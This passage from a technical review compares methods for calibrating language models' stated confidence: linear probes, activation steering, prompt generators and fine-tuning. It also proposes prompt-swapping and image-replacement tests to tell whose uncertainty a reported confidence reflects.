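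### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, it calculates lists of numbers called activations at each layer. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted on labelled examples to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted such probes to 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They had each model answer every question 50 times and used the share of right answers as its true accuracy on that question. In Qwen2.5-7B, the output of a probe that read the activations before the model began to answer had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy in groups of similar questions. Nobody had asked the model about its confidence in that test, so the activations contained information about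 likely errors even without such a question.

They then fitted a second probe to predict the model's stated confidence. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space. The cosine between the two directions, which would be 1 if they were the same and 0 if they were at right angles, stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two directions were barely more alike than random ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models' activations contain a usable estimate of their own accuracy, but that the models fail to use it when they state a confidence.

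That conclusion is probably a little too strong. Two probes can point in different directions and still give related predictions, because the activations they read are correlated. Miao and Ungar compared larger sets of directions to address this and again found little overlap. But when they calculated the directions another way, the cosine was 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it also had to solve the problem. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. But the combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, so no written reasoning could have affected the rating.

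Their remedy is to shift the model's activations until its stated confidence matches the probe's estimate. To find the direction, they gave the model the same questions with eleven different notes about how confident to be, then subtracted the average activations for low stated confidence from those for high stated confidence. Adding or subtracting this direction varied Llama's average confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. For each new question, the probe estimates the accuracy and a program sets the size of the shift.

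| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

Steering had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) on all three models, and SteerConf did worse than the plain request on Llama. These ECEs compare average confidence with average accuracy over 50 samples per question, so they can't be compared with ECEs in other papers. Miao and Ungar don't report AUROC. Steering adds no information to the probe's estimate, so a developer who can read the activations could show the user the probe's number instead.

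However, probes may be less reliable on new questions. *Rewarding Doubt* includes a probe as a baseline. On TriviaQA, the probe was as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model, with an ECE of 0.019, but on MedQA its AUROC was only 0.551, against 0.665 for the fine-tuned model.

### Whose uncertainty the number expresses

A guidance prompt could affect the downstream model's stated confidence in two ways. It may help the model use information it already has, for example by directing it to features of the image that turn out to be unclear. Or the generator may infer from the question's wording that it is hard and write a prompt that makes the downstream model state a lower confidence, in which case the downstream model only passes on the generator's estimate.

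The second explanation is plausible. Miao and Ungar's eleven notes changed the stated confidence on the same question, so text alone can change it without changing what the model knows. The generator could also have learned which questions tend to be hard, as Ulmer and colleagues' question-only predictor did. The *Prompt4Trust* results fit either explanation, or a mixture.

A confidence predictor openly gives an outside estimate, which can be better calibrated than the model's own. Problems arise when people mistake an outside estimate for the model's own judgment of the case. A radiologist who sees 90% beside an answer may think the model found this scan easy to read. If the number instead reflects how easy such questions usually are, it will stay at 90% for a blurred scan or a rare abnormality, when a warning would be most useful. It might not fall even if a fault in the hospital's software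 sent the model black images. An auditor would also have to examine the generator, because changes to it could alter the reported confidence while the answering model stayed the same.

Swapping guidance prompts between questions would help to tell the two apart. The shuffling test proposed earlier checks whether performance drops, but the direction in which each confidence moves is more informative. For example, the downstream model might state 85% confidence on an easy question and 45% on a hard one when each has its own guidance prompt.

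| Source of the confidence | Easy question, hard question's prompt | Hard question, easy question's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream model's own estimate | 85% | 45% |
| Generator's estimate, passed on | 45% | 85% |
| Both equally | 65% | 65% |

The swaps should be between questions about the same kind of image, because advice about brain scans could confuse a model given a chest X-ray. Running 100 questions with each of 20 guidance prompts would produce 2,000 answers, and the researchers could calculate how much of the variation in confidence comes from the questions and how much from the prompts. They could also calculate AUROC separately for each prompt. Since the prompt would be the same for all 100 questions, any remaining discrimination would have to come from the downstream model.

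That model might still be estimating difficulty from the question's wording, so a second test should change only the image. The generator never receives the image, so its text can stay the same when a black square or another patient's scan replaces the original. If accuracy drops and confidence doesn't, the confidence score reflects little of the evidence in the image. Senoglu and colleagues train their models on a version of this test. When they removed the part of the loss that links changes in confidence to changes in accuracy, MedGemma's AUROC on OmniMedVQA fell from 0.926 to 0.736.

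### The methods compared

The table lists the methods covered so far. Its figures come from different models and datasets, so they indicate what each method has achieved in some setting but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled questions | Extra cost per answer | Accuracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | Text only | None, or a few hundred to choose the wording | Little, unless it asks for reasoning | Can rise or fall | Inconsistent; step-by-step reasoning helped most often |
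| Record of past mistakes | Text only | None from the developer's own task | 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of input | Little change | Better on some models, worse on others |
| Agreement among answers | Text only | None | About 20 more answers | Little change, or a few points lower | Often good; AUROC 0.82 on TriviaQA |
| SteerConf | Text only | None | About four more answers | Within three points | AUROC up by 0.08 and 0.18 on PMC-VQA |
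| Recalibration | Text only | A few hundred | Almost none | No change | No change without a second signal |
| Searched prompt | Text only | About 600 in Reflective Prompt Tuning | A longer prompt | Usually higher | Seldom measured; higher for GPT-4 |
| Prompt generator | Text only | 6,000 in *Prompt4Trust* | One short text from a small model | Up on the training model, down about three points on two others | More accurate high-confidence answers; AUROC unknown |
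| Direct predictor | Text only | 2,000 to 13,500 | One pass through a smaller model | No change | AUROC 0.83 for Vicuna; small average gain for GPT-4o |
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 2,000 or more | None | Usually within two points, with safeguards | AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86 on TriviaQA |
| Linear probe | Activations | Thousands in typical use | Almost none | No change | AUROC 0.82 on TriviaQA, 0.55 on MedQA |
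| Steering | Activations | As for the probe | A separate pass for the confidence | No change if the answer comes from its own pass | Not reported |
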